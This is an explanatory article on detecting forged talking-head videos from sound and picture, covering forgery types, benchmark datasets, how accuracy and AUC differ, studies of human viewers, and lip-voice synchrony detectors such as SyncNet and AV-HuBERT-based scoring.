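# Detecting forged talking-head videos from sound and picture together, compared with human judgement

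## What is a forged talking-head video, and how is detection scored?

A talking-head video shows one person speaking, with the face and usually the shoulders in view, such as a newsreader at a desk, a politician making a statement, or a colleague on a video call. Software can now forge the face, the lip movements, the voice, or all three, and the result is commonly called a deepfake. A forger can alter one channel, the picture or the sound, and leave the other unchanged. Detection means judging from the recording itself whether either channel has been altered. People judge by watching and listening, while software computes a score for how suspicious the video is. A single-channel detector uses only the picture or only the sound, and an audio-visual detector uses both.

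### What the forger changes and what stays genuine

Detectors look for traces of a change, so it matters which parts of a video the forger has left unaltered. In *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026) attribute many failures of detectors in real use to treating all forgeries as the same problem.

A face swap puts another person's face on the speaker. In *BabelFake*, Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach (2026) ran four face-swap tools on webcam recordings of consenting participants. All four changed the speaker's apparent identity but kept the original motion, facial expression and soundtrack, so the lips in a face swap still follow the words the real speaker said.

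In a lip-sync forgery, software takes real footage of a speaker and regenerates the mouth region to fit a soundtrack the forger has chosen. The eyes, head movement, clothing and background all come from the original footage. The soundtrack may be a synthetic voice or a genuine recording of the same person from another occasion.

Portrait animation software makes a single still image speak, using either a soundtrack or a video of someone else to guide the lips, expressions and head movements. Little in the picture is genuine except the likeness, although the sound may be a real recording. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 23,712 of these fakes for *FairTalking-Bench* by pairing 2,964 portraits with recorded speech and running each pair through eight tools.

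A fully generated clip can be made from a written prompt alone, without any recording of the event. Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *What I See is What I Hear*, explain why this complicates detection. Detectors look for traces left by altering an authentic recording, such as a mismatch between a changed channel and an untouched one, but a fully generated clip has no untouched channel.

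Voice cloning produces new speech in a particular person's voice. Text-to-speech software generates the speech from written text and a short sample of the voice, so the timing and delivery are new. Voice conversion changes the voice in an existing recording but keeps the words and their timing. When a forger lays the new sound over old footage, converted speech still roughly matches the lip movements, while speech made from text generally does not. A forger can also replace a few words of an otherwise authentic recording. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Audiovisual Deepfake Detection*, consider such partial fakes harder to detect than fully synthetic speech.

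### Four combinations of picture and sound

The sound and the picture can each be real or fake, which gives four combinations. *FakeAVCeleb* (Khalid, Tariq and colleagues, 2021) built a dataset around these combinations and labelled each clip with its combination. The table adds an everyday example of each and shows whether a flawless detector could catch it from sound alone or picture alone.

| Picture | Sound | Everyday example | Picture-only detector | Sound-only detector |
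|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | A television interview, posted unaltered | Nothing to catch | Nothing to catch |
| Real | Fake | Authentic footage of a company's director, with a cloned voice announcing a merger | Cannot catch it | Can catch it |
| Fake | Real | A caller on a video chat who wears someone else's face and speaks in their own voice | Can catch it | Cannot catch it |
| Fake | Fake | An advertisement in which a celebrity's regenerated mouth and cloned voice recommend an investment | Can catch it | Can catch it |

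Better software cannot change the two "cannot" entries. If the picture is authentic, a picture-only detector receives the same frames as it would from the genuine video, so it gives the same score. A forger who trims or re-compresses the footage while adding the new voice may leave traces in the frames, but honest editing leaves the same traces. For the same reason, a sound-only detector cannot detect a face swap that leaves the original sound unchanged.

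Segna and colleagues tested two versions of a sound-only detector on their four kinds of face swap, all of which keep the authentic soundtrack. In every test, the AUC was between 48.7% and 51.4%, where 50% is chance.

Profoundly deaf people judge talking-head videos almost entirely by the picture. Pasternak and colleagues showed such clips to 80 viewers with different degrees of hearing. When only the sound was fake, hearing viewers caught 90.3% of the forgeries and profoundly deaf viewers caught 41.2%. But the same deaf viewers also called 33.3% of the genuine clips fake, and with 17 people in the group, the difference between 41.2% and 33.3% is small enough to be due to chance.

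The limit can also cap a detector's score. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking Illusions*, compared people with five detectors on 40 clips. Half the clips were fake, and in 4 of the fakes only the sound was false. One detector, LipForensics, examines only mouth movements in the picture. Even with no avoidable mistakes, it would have labelled those 4 clips as real and scored 36 out of 40, or 90%.

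When both the sound and the picture are fake, an audio-only or a video-only detector could catch the forgery. An audio-visual detector can also check the sound against the picture.

### FakeAVCeleb and DFDC

Researchers train and test detectors on shared collections of labelled videos, and two of these recur in work on sound and picture together.

FakeAVCeleb contains 500 real videos and 19,500 fakes. The real videos are English-language YouTube clips, one for each of 500 celebrities, half of them men and half women. The clips average 7.8 seconds. Khalid and colleagues made the fake voices by transcribing each clip with speech recognition, then giving a cloning tool the transcript and a sample of the speaker's voice. They faked the picture with two face-swap programs and a lip-sync program, Wav2Lip. Of the fakes, 9,000 have a fake picture with real sound, and 10,000 have both fake, with Wav2Lip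 fitting the lips to the cloned speech.

The remaining 500 clips have a cloned voice over authentic footage. The cloned speech does not follow the timing of the original, so the lips do not match it. A detector that checks only synchrony, the moment-by-moment match between speech and mouth, should detect these clips easily, but success on them is little evidence that a detector would catch a more careful forgery of the same type.

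The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) dataset comes from a public competition that Facebook organised. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes 128,154 clips, 104,500 of them fake, drawn from footage of 960 paid actors in ordinary indoor and outdoor settings. The forgeries are mainly face swaps. About 79% of the test clips built from this footage have added disturbances, such as blur, noise or shapes drifting across the frame, that make detection harder.

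Some DFDC clips, both real and fake, have a converted voice, but the organisers did not count a changed voice as a deepfake. A video with an authentic face and a false voice is therefore "real" in DFDC but "fake" in FakeAVCeleb. Khalid and colleagues say instead that DFDC labels a video fake even when only the voice is false, but the organisers' own description is probably more reliable. On either account, the labels do not show which channel is false, so DFDC is mostly a test of the picture.

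Forgeries make up 97.5% of FakeAVCeleb, 83.9% of the DFDC training set and 50% of the DFDC test sets. None of these figures is close to the share in everyday video, and the share of forgeries strongly affects what "percentage correct" means.

### Accuracy and its two kinds of error

Accuracy is the share of all videos that a judge, human or machine, labels correctly. It lumps together two different errors. A missed fake is a forgery that the judge takes for real; for human viewers, the share of fakes they miss is the deception rate. A false alarm is a real video that the judge calls fake, and the false alarm rate is the share of real videos that the judge gets wrong in this way. If *p* is the share of fakes in the test, then

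accuracy = *p* × (1 − share of fakes missed) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − false alarm rate).

Suppose two judges each watch 50 real and 50 fake videos. The suspicious judge catches 48 fakes but also calls 18 real videos fake. The trusting judge catches only 32 fakes but calls just 2 real videos fake. Both are right about 80 of the 100 videos. If their error rates hold on a set of 1,000 videos with 10 fakes, the suspicious judge's accuracy falls to about 64%, with about 356 false alarms. The trusting judge's accuracy rises to about 96%, with about 40 false alarms, even though this judge still misses more than a third of the fakes.

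Dolhansky and colleagues suggest that the ratio of forged to real videos on the open internet may be below one in a million. At one in a million, even a detector with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would flag about a thousand genuine videos for each fake that exists. For searching large streams of video, they therefore prefer to score detectors by precision, the share of flagged videos that are fake.

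Chance level is the score that guessing would earn. On a test with equal numbers of real and fake clips, tossing a coin gives 50% accuracy on average, and so does always answering "real". On an unbalanced test, a fixed answer can score much higher. Calling every clip in FakeAVCeleb fake would give 97.5% accuracy. In Wu and colleagues' dataset, about 89% of the videos are fake. Two of the detectors they tried, TALL and CNNDetection, had accuracies of 88.5% and 11.2%, which is roughly what one would expect if TALL called nearly everything fake and CNNDetection called nearly everything real. Their AUCs of 35.8% and 45.9% show that neither could usefully tell real videos from fake ones.

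### AUC, and why it is not a percentage correct

Most detectors output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a video counts as fake. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed fakes. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots the share of fakes caught against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real video. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50% whatever the mix of real and fake videos, and a figure well below 50% means that the detector tends to give real videos more suspicious scores than fakes.

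Suppose three fakes score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three real videos score 0.45, 0.3 and 0.2. The fake scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a fake and a real video, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 89%. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector labels five of the six videos correctly. With the threshold at 0.95, it labels all six videos real and gets only three right, but the AUC is still 89% because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

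The gap can be just as wide in practice. In *REALIS* (2026), a study of AI-generated still images, one detector had an AUC of 81% but caught only 12% of the fakes at its default threshold, because nearly all images, real and generated, scored below it. A detector with a very high AUC can also miss most fakes. After training on *FairTalking-Bench* videos, a detector called FTCN reached an AUC of 99.5%, but it caught 37.0% of the fakes when Wu and colleagues held it to a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

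A viewer who answers "real" or "fake" applies a personal threshold, and the percentage correct depends on where that threshold lies. Hashmi and colleagues told their viewers that each of the 40 clips had an even chance of being fake, but 59% of the answers were "real". A bias like this can lower a viewer's accuracy but doesn't affect a detector's AUC, which is calculated without real-or-fake verdicts.

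The suspicious and the trusting judge show how much this can matter. Assume, as researchers on perception often do, that a judge's impressions of real videos follow one bell curve and impressions of fakes follow another of the same width. The distance between the two curves, in units of that width (standard deviations), is known as *d′*:

*d′* = *z*(share of fakes caught) − *z*(false alarm rate),

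where *z* turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Both judges come out at a *d′* of about 2.1. They are equally good at telling real from fake and merely draw the line in different places. A detector with the same *d′* would have an AUC of about 93%. So 80% correct and an AUC of 93% can describe the same ability, and anyone who set the two figures side by side would credit the machine with a 13-point lead that does not exist.

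The conversion is accurate only if the bell-curve assumption holds. It is safer to fix the detector's threshold in advance and count its correct answers on the same videos the viewers judged, or to ask viewers for graded ratings and compute an AUC from those. The detector and the viewers should also be scored on the same unit, either frames or clips. Khalid and colleagues computed their AUCs over single frames, whereas a viewer sees a whole clip.

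Deception rates also need to be compared with how often viewers call genuine videos fake. Segna and colleagues had viewers rate videos on a four-point scale from real to fake, and half of the 20 clips from one face-swap tool, InSwapper, passed as real. The viewers still did better than guessing, because they called only 12.4% of genuine videos fake and so were about four times as likely to suspect an InSwapper clip as a genuine one.

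## How well do people judge these videos, and what do they go by?

In recent studies, viewers' average accuracy on talking-head videos with sound ranges from just over 50% to 88%. The clips and viewing conditions differ between studies. Some researchers imitate a news feed, while others sit with viewers and ask them to explain their judgements.

### Short clips in a simulated news feed

In *As Good As A Coin Toss*, Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024) asked 1,276 adults in North America to judge whether images, sound recordings and videos were authentic or synthetic, using two online surveys designed to resemble a news feed. Participants scrolled through the items in random order, could replay the clips, and saw reminders to keep to their usual browsing pace. Nobody told them what share of the items was synthetic or whether their answers were right. Each video showed one person speaking for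 five to six seconds with the face in full view. The fakes were made with publicly available tools, including face-swap, lip-sync and voice-cloning software. They all dated from before 2023, so newer fakes may be harder to spot.

Average accuracy over all the items was 51.2%, but about half of the judgements were of still images, on which people scored 49.4%. They scored 50.7% on silent video, 53.7% on sound alone and 54.5% on video with sound. The comparison is cleaner for the thirty videos that appeared with sound in one survey and without it in the other. Accuracy on those was 55.9% with sound and 50.7% without. Groh and colleagues had also found, using political speeches, that sound helps. Cooke and colleagues describe the effect as small, at 0.11 standard deviations, in the version they published in 2025, *As Good as a Coin Toss*. Sound helped by 5.5 points when viewers knew the language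 and by 4.3 points when they didn't, so most of the benefit does not depend on understanding the words.

Participants leaned towards answering "authentic". Across all media, they called 38.8% of the synthetic items and 35.4% of the authentic items fake, a difference of only 3.4 percentage points.

Among videos with sound, viewers caught 49% of the fakes in which both picture and sound were synthetic, and 43.4% of those in which only the picture was. Cooke and colleagues suggest that viewers have more flaws to notice when both are synthetic. They did not test authentic footage with a false voice.

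These viewers did better than guessing, although they caught fewer than half of the fakes. Of the thirty repeated videos, half were authentic and half had a synthetic picture. Viewers averaged 55.9% correct on the whole set and 43.4% on the fakes, which implies about 68% on the authentic videos. They therefore wrongly suspected about 32% of the authentic videos, only somewhat less than the 43.4% of fakes they caught.

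### Which forgeries viewers miss

Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026), in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, found that fakes were harder to catch when both picture and sound were forged. They took 48 clips from each of two datasets, AV-Deepfake1M and the Trusted Media Challenge (TMC), split equally among the four combinations of real and fake picture and sound. Ten paid online workers judged each clip. The table gives the share of judgements in which workers took a fake for real.

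| What was fake | AV-Deepfake1M | TMC |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 45.0% | 28.3% |
| Picture only | 58.3% | 23.3% |
| Both | 60.8% | 58.3% |

Workers may have missed so many of the clips in which both the sound and the picture were forged because a forger who makes both can match them to each other, while changing only one may leave a mismatch. But each figure is based on only 12 clips, and a few unusually good forgeries could produce the same pattern. Together with Cooke and colleagues' result, the evidence does not support a general rule that fakes are harder for people to detect when only the sound or only the picture is forged.

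The workers missed 54.7% of the fakes from AV-Deepfake1M and 36.7% of those from TMC. Their false alarm rate was 22.5% on both sets. The TMC clips were longer, with a median of 56 seconds against 7, which gave workers more to judge from, although the two sets also differ in other ways. When Soprano and colleagues took the majority verdict of the ten workers on each AV-Deepfake1M clip, individual slips cancelled out and false alarms fell to 8.3%. But the vote could not correct mistakes that most workers shared, and the share of missed fakes rose to 72.2%.

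### Watching again, with the answers

Repeated viewing with feedback raises accuracy somewhat. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, had 110 people judge 40 clips from FakeAVCeleb, half of them fake, and then judge the same 40 again in a new order. After each answer the screen showed whether the clip was real or fake, so every viewer had seen all the correct answers before the second round. They then did the same with 40 clips from DFDC.

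| Clips | Round | Accuracy | Fakes missed | Real clips called fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeAVCeleb | First | 63.30% | 48.95% | 24.45% |
| FakeAVCeleb | Second | 67.98% | 38.82% | 25.23% |
| DFDC | First | 59.52% | 53.41% | 27.55% |
| DFDC | Second | 68.16% | 38.59% | 25.09% |

Nearly all of the gain came from catching more fakes. False alarms hardly changed, so viewers probably got better at telling these clips apart rather than just answering "fake" more often. But they may have remembered some of the answers. Because the second round contained no new clips, the experiment can't show whether feedback would help with an unfamiliar video. The larger gain on DFDC is also hard to interpret, since everyone did that set last and had more practice by then.

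In the second round, viewers changed their answers on 27.55% of the FakeAVCeleb clips and 32.91% of the DFDC clips, and many of the changes were for the worse. On FakeAVCeleb, they corrected 709 wrong answers but changed 503 right ones to wrong, even though on-screen feedback had confirmed those answers in the first round. They also repeated more than half of their original mistakes on that set after being corrected.

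The FakeAVCeleb results almost certainly come from the same data as *Unmasking Illusions*, the 2024 comparison of people and five detectors by Hashmi and colleagues, so they do not independently confirm it. In both papers, Hashmi and colleagues report 110 participants with the same split by sex, native language and computing skill, and the same rise from 63.30% to 67.98%, with the same test statistic. In the 2026 paper, they cite the earlier accuracy figure as previous research and do not mention an overlap. The DFDC results are new, although they come from the same 110 people.

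Advice beforehand seems to do even less than feedback. In Hashmi and colleagues' 2024 paper, half of the viewers first read a note on what to look for, such as lips out of step with the words or odd shadows around the face, but it made no significant difference to their accuracy. Prior knowledge made no significant difference in Cooke and colleagues' survey either. People who called themselves highly familiar with deepfakes scored 51.9%, and people who had never heard of them or knew little about them scored 51.1%. Older participants did worse than younger ones, most of all on items with sound, but age explained only about 4% of the variation between people.

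### Confidence

After finishing both rounds on FakeAVCeleb, Hashmi and colleagues' viewers rated their confidence in their answers at 77.63% on average, about 12 points above their accuracy of 65.64% over the two rounds. On DFDC their confidence averaged 76.66%, about 13 points above their accuracy of 63.84%. The gap persisted even though, by the end of each set, the average viewer had seen on screen that more than 25 of their 80 answers were wrong. More confident viewers were somewhat more accurate on FakeAVCeleb (a correlation of 0.36), but confidence and accuracy were not significantly related on DFDC.

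Hashmi and colleagues asked for one confidence rating per dataset, so their results can't show whether people know which of their answers are likely to be wrong. Pasternak and colleagues, who tested viewers with different degrees of hearing, asked for a rating after every clip. Hearing viewers' confidence closely followed their accuracy, and 7.4% of their confident answers were wrong, compared with 17.7% for viewers with hearing loss. Overconfidence is common but not universal. It may also be worse for forgeries than for real videos, as Chen and Goh (2026) found in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, a study of 195 people.

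### The cues people cite

Pasternak and colleagues also asked their 80 viewers to explain each verdict. They tested everyone in person: 31 hearing people, 15 who were hard of hearing, 17 who were profoundly deaf, and 17 with cochlear implants, devices that stimulate the auditory nerve directly. Each person judged 30 clips, half of them fake, of American politicians and newscasters. The clips lasted 11 or 23 seconds, and viewers could replay them. Hearing viewers were right 88.0% of the time and the others 76.4%. The difference came mostly from false alarms, which had a rate of 11.2% among hearing viewers and 29.7% among the rest.

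Viewers mentioned movement in 38.1% of their judgements, more often than anything else. One deaf viewer said of a clip, "it looks like they just put a moving mouth on a still face". The match between sound and picture came next, at 30.9%. Profoundly deaf viewers mentioned it about half as often (16.1%) and relied more on blur and sharpness (24.3%). They could still use some evidence from the mouth and throat, such as whether the Adam's apple moved during speech.

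Some cues were strong evidence of forgery but seldom came up. Viewers mentioned how the face joined its surroundings on 16.8% of the fakes and 3.0% of the genuine clips. When they mentioned it, they were right on 97.7% of the fakes and only 36.1% of the genuine clips. These accuracy figures are less informative than how often the cue came up, because they mostly reflect that someone who reports a bad join will usually answer "fake".

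Viewers cited good synchrony between sound and picture as a reason to believe a clip and poor synchrony as a reason to doubt it, so they mentioned it almost as often on genuine clips (29.0%) as on fakes (32.8%). When they cited it, they were right on 85.9% of genuine clips and 87.1% of fakes, compared with 80.9% over all judgements. They mentioned it on 45.3% of clips with text-to-speech voices but only 29.4% of those with converted voices, which keep the original timing and so leave fewer mismatches to notice.

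Pasternak and colleagues had removed forgeries that were visibly out of sync, so viewers would probably find this cue more useful against careless forgers. But viewers gave their reasons after deciding, and people do not always know what swayed them. Soprano and colleagues' workers often suspected the wrong channel. When they correctly flagged a TMC clip in which only the sound was fake, they blamed the picture alone 72.1% of the time and the sound alone 1.2% of the time. On AV-Deepfake1M, they correctly blamed the sound alone in 50.0% of such cases.

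### A soundtrack one second late

For *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues filmed an actor in 2023 giving a talk of about seven and a half minutes on viruses. They then made three altered versions, one with the soundtrack delayed by one second, one with a ghostly double image, and one with an echo on the voice. Each of 355 American viewers watched either the original or one of the altered versions, then said whether they thought it had been digitally altered.

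| Version | "Yes" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 10% | 43% |
| Echo on the voice | 23% | 33% |
| Sound one second late | 41% | 37% |
| Double image | 63% | 23% |

A one-second delay is long enough for the mouth to move several syllables ahead of the words, yet fewer than half of the viewers concluded that the video had been altered. The others may still have noticed the delay, since the question measured only what they concluded. Lag is familiar from poor connections and careless uploads, so a viewer could notice it without suspecting a forgery. Viewers of the delayed version also found the speaker less vivid than viewers of the original did, and gave lower ratings for liking.

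Viewers of the out-of-sync video did not rate the message as significantly less credible than viewers of the unaltered video did. Poor synchrony can worsen the impression a speaker makes while the message keeps its credibility. However, Wegmann and colleagues tested only one delay, and the mismatches in a lip-sync forgery are usually much smaller, so the result does not show how small a mismatch people can detect.

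In a related experiment, Wegmann and colleagues tested 365 viewers using synthetic versions of the same talk. When both the face and the voice were synthetic, 54% of viewers suspected the video, compared with 42% for the face alone, 32% for the voice alone and 14% for the original. This order agrees with Cooke and colleagues' finding that a second forged channel helps viewers spot forgeries, but it comes from a single talk.

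### What "cannot reliably judge" means

Researchers often conclude that people cannot reliably detect deepfakes. This could mean that viewers do no better than guessing, or that they do better but not well enough to be relied on. The table compares the groups by *d′*, which measures how well a judge separates real from fake and is 0 for guessing. The values come from each group's average rates, and for Hashmi and colleagues' viewers they cover only the first round.

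| Viewers and clips | Fakes caught | Real clips called fake | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooke and colleagues, video with sound | about 45% | about 32% | 0.4 |
| Hashmi and colleagues, DFDC | 46.6% | 27.6% | 0.5 |
| Soprano and colleagues, AV-Deepfake1M | 45.3% | 22.5% | 0.6 |
| Hashmi and colleagues, FakeAVCeleb | 51.1% | 24.5% | 0.7 |
| Soprano and colleagues, TMC | 63.3% | 22.5% | 1.1 |
| Pasternak and colleagues, viewers with hearing loss | 82.5% | 29.7% | 1.5 |
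| Pasternak and colleagues, hearing viewers | 87.1% | 11.2% | 2.3 |

Every group did better than guessing, but most only modestly. Given one real and one fake clip, a viewer with a *d′* of 0.4 would pick out the fake about 61% of the time, and a viewer with a *d′* of 2.3 about 95% of the time. Viewing conditions probably explain some of that difference. Cooke and colleagues' participants scrolled past clips of a few seconds at browsing pace, while Pasternak and colleagues' viewers watched longer clips and had to justify each answer. But the clips and forgery tools also differed, so these studies can't show how much careful viewing contributes.

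*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel and colleagues, 2024) supports the claim that people perform at chance. It combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found that overall detection was not significantly above chance, which is weaker than showing that people guess. The preprint, *As good as chance*, describes detection of fake audio as being at chance level, but the combined estimate is 62.08%, with an interval from 38.23% to 83.18%. That interval is wide enough to be compatible with guessing and with being right four times out of five.

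Where fakes are rare, most "fake" verdicts would be wrong, even from the best of these viewers. Half of the clips in Pasternak and colleagues' test were fake, and about 89% of the hearing viewers' "fake" verdicts were correct. If only one video in a hundred were fake, the same error rates would make about 7% of those verdicts correct. With the first-round error rates from FakeAVCeleb, the figure would be about 2%.

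## How can software measure whether lips and voice match?

Some speech sounds require a visible lip position. A speaker has to close both lips for *p*, *b* and *m*, and bring the lower lip up to the teeth for *f* and *v*. If the lips stay parted during a clear *m* on the soundtrack, the mouth in the picture did not make that sound. *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Phoneme-Viseme Mismatches* applies this check to words with an M, B or P sound, comparing the phoneme (the unit of sound) with the viseme (the mouth shape that goes with it). The check suits forgeries that change only a few words, because a single badly formed *m* can raise suspicion.

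But lip shape only partly determines the sound. "Pat", "bat" and "mat" look almost identical in a silent video because the differences arise in the throat and nose. The tongue forms *t*, *d*, *n*, *k* and *g* mostly out of sight. Open lips during an *m* are strong evidence against a video, but closed lips are only weak evidence in its favour, since they fit *p* and *b* equally well. A forger who changed "bad" to "mad" would leave almost no mismatch between lips and voice. Software has to combine evidence from many sounds, so longer clips are easier to judge.

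Gupta (2024), in *Perceptual Synchronization Scoring of Dubbed Content using Phoneme-Viseme Agreement*, applies the idea to whole utterances in dubbed films. Gupta's software predicts a mouth shape for each phoneme in the new soundtrack, based partly on the shapes the speaker's lips have just made, and compares it with the lips on screen. Most forgery detectors don't use a list of sounds and shapes, but neural networks that learn the correspondence from ordinary video.

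### SyncNet: finding the best offset

Chung and Zisserman (2016) designed SyncNet, the best-known of these networks, to correct television broadcasts in which sound and picture had drifted apart, sometimes by several hundred milliseconds. In *Out of time*, they cite a 1998 broadcasting standard, according to which an average viewer notices the error once the sound is about 125 milliseconds late or 45 milliseconds early.

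SyncNet has two encoders, one for pictures and one for sound. The picture encoder takes five consecutive frames of the mouth area, which last 0.2 seconds. The sound encoder takes 0.2 seconds of audio, represented as the energy in 13 frequency bands at 20 successive moments. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents that input. Both lists have 256 numbers, so the software can calculate a distance between them.

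Training makes that distance meaningful. Chung and Zisserman used 606 hours of BBC news programmes. For a matched pair, they took five frames and the sound that went with them. For a mismatched pair, they kept the frames but took the sound from up to two seconds earlier or later in the same clip. The voice and the face were then the same in both kinds of pair, so the network had to learn the timing and could not get by on recognising the speaker. If *d* is the distance between the two embeddings, the training penalty for a pair is

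- matched pair: *d*²
- mismatched pair: max(*m* − *d*, 0)²

where *m* is a fixed margin. The penalty pulls matched embeddings together and pushes mismatched ones apart until they are at least *m* away from each other. This is known as a contrastive objective. Nobody had to label the videos by hand, but some of the broadcasts contained dubbed speech. Chung and Zisserman therefore trained the network once, used it to discard supposedly matched pairs with large distances, and trained it again on the rest.

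For a new video, SyncNet measures the distance between each five-frame stretch and the sound at every offset up to one second either way, then averages the distances for each offset over the clip. The offset with the smallest average is the estimated timing error. The confidence is the median of these averages minus the minimum, so it is high when one offset fits much better than the others. The table shows two invented videos, with only five offsets each for simplicity.

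| Sound moved by | −2 frames | −1 frame | 0 | +1 frame | +2 frames | Median | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 12 | 11 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| Video B | 10 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 2 |

In both videos, the lips and voice match best when the sound keeps its original timing. In video A, the match gets much worse as soon as the sound is shifted, as expected if these lips produced this speech. In video B, the match is only slightly better with the original timing than with the sound shifted.

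A delay does not lower the confidence. If video A's soundtrack were one frame out, the distances might be 12, 12, 11, 6 and 11, which would give an offset of one frame and still a confidence of 5. Chung and Zisserman got a confidence of 6 to 7 both for a synchronised clip and for one whose sound ran ahead of the picture, while a clip with unrelated sound had no clear minimum distance. The confidence is usually more useful than the offset for detecting forgeries, because authentic videos can also have a delay between sound and picture.

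A single 0.2-second sample is often uninformative, for instance because the speaker has paused. SyncNet found the right offset 81% of the time from one sample, and more than 99% of the time when averaging over a clip. Chung and Zisserman counted an answer as right if a person could not notice the remaining error.

This success rate applies to finding a time shift in authentic footage, which is easier than recognising a forgery. In *A Deep Dive Into Neural Synchrony Evaluation for Audio-visual Translation*, Nayak, Schuler and colleagues (2022) note that researchers have since reused SyncNet to judge local mismatches, where the lips fit the sound at one moment and not at the next. SyncNet can do badly outside its original task. In *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech-Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization*, Zong, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a reproduced SyncNet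 to sort real videos from forgeries, and it classified only 25.6% of the real videos as real.

A later detector, AVAD, looks at how the offset changes during a clip. In *Self-Supervised Video Forensics by Audio-Visual Anomaly Detection* (2023), a synchronisation network estimates the offset at each moment, and a second network, trained only on real videos, estimates how probable that sequence of offsets is. When Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested AVAD for *SpeechForensics*, its success depended heavily on the type of forgery. Its AUC was 93.9% on the lip-sync forgeries in FakeAVCeleb that kept the original face, but 53% to 54% on the face swaps, which is little better than chance.

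### AV-HuBERT: embeddings that depend on context

Each SyncNet embedding covers only a fifth of a second, which is too short for most words, so it can reflect a sound and a mouth shape but hardly the sentence they belong to. Many newer detectors instead use AV-HuBERT, a speech network that Shi and colleagues published in 2022. It processes a whole clip at once, so the embedding for each frame also depends on the speech before and after it.

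The training doesn't require transcripts. Software first sorts short frames of speech into clusters of similar sounds, and each frame's cluster number serves as its rough label. The training procedure then hides parts of the sound and the picture, and the network has to predict the labels of the hidden frames from what remains. To fill a gap of several frames, it has to learn patterns that span syllables and words. After a round of training, the software sorts the speech again using the network's own embeddings, which gives the next round better labels.

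Training sometimes removes the sound or the picture entirely, so the network must predict the same labels from the lips alone or the sound alone. This brings the embedding of a spoken syllable close to the embedding of the lip movements that produce it. A detector can run AV-HuBERT once on a video's picture and once on its sound, then compare the results. Liang and colleagues used a version trained on two collections of real speech, with 433 and 1,326 hours of video.

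One can lay out the comparison as a similarity matrix, with a row for each video frame and a column for each frame of sound. Each cell contains the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Here is an invented matrix for four frames:

| | Sound 1 | Sound 2 | Sound 3 | Sound 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lips 1** | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
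| **Lips 2** | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Lips 3** | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| **Lips 4** | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

When the similarities are drawn as an image, with higher values in lighter colours, a matched video shows a bright diagonal line from top left to bottom right. If the sound is late, the line moves sideways but stays parallel to the diagonal. If the sound belongs to other speech, no line appears, and if a forger has replaced a few words, the line breaks off and resumes. SyncNet's search in effect averages along each parallel line in turn, using distances instead of similarities.

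### Turning the match into a score

Liang and colleagues use AV-HuBERT without any further training. Their detector, SpeechForensics, averages the similarity along the diagonal:

score = (1/*T*) × Σₜ cos(*v*ₜ, *a*ₜ),

where *T* is the number of frames, and *v*ₜ and *a*ₜ are the picture and sound embeddings of frame *t*. The diagonal of the invented matrix averages 0.65. The detector repeats the calculation with the sound moved by up to a fixed number of frames in either direction and keeps the highest average. A low score means that even the best offset gives a poor match, and the detector labels the video fake. In Liang and colleagues' tests, a cut-off of about 0.3 separated nearly all real videos from nearly all fakes.

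The search worked best when it covered 31 offsets, about 0.6 seconds either way. A delay within that range doesn't lower an authentic video's score. Wegmann and colleagues delayed the actor's talk by a full second, which is outside the range, so it would probably get a low score even though its words and lip movements were authentic.

Liang and colleagues also tried dynamic time warping, a more flexible alignment that lets the offset vary during the clip. It lowered the AUC from 97.6% to 93.7% on FaceForensics++, an older collection of face swaps and transferred facial expressions. They suggest that the delay is less steady in fakes than in real videos, so stretching and squeezing the sound to fit removes the mismatch that would have identified them. Detection improved with longer clips, up to about 16 seconds.

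*Detecting Deepfakes Without Seeing Any* (2023) had already used ready-made AV-HuBERT embeddings in a similar way. It treats detection as fact-checking. Presenting a talking-head video as genuine implies that the sound and picture come from the same event, and a poor match between them is evidence against that claim.

Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues (2024), in *Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning*, add a small trainable network to the embeddings. They call the detector AVH-Align. For any pair of a sound frame *a* and a video frame *v*, the network calculates an alignment score *s*(*a*, *v*). For each sound frame, training rewards the network for picking out the right video frame from 30 neighbouring ones, which span a little over a second. Shahzad, Hashmi and colleagues (2026), who reuse the component in *SAVe*, write the objective,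 known as InfoNCE, in this form:

*p*ᵢ = exp *s*(*a*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp *s*(*a*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ)

loss = −(1/*T*) × Σᵢ log *p*ᵢ

The sum over *j* runs through the video frames near frame *i*, including frame *i*. Suppose the right frame scores 3 and the only two other candidates score 1 and 0. Then *p* is about 0.84 and the loss for that frame is 0.17. If all three had the same score, *p* would be one third and the loss 1.10. Training lowers the loss by raising the score of the right frame relative to its neighbours.

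InfoNCE is a contrastive objective like SyncNet's training rule, which handles one pair at a time, but it compares many candidates at once. Most of the wrong candidates are hard to rule out. Two frames 40 milliseconds apart show nearly the same mouth shape, so the network has to detect small differences in timing.

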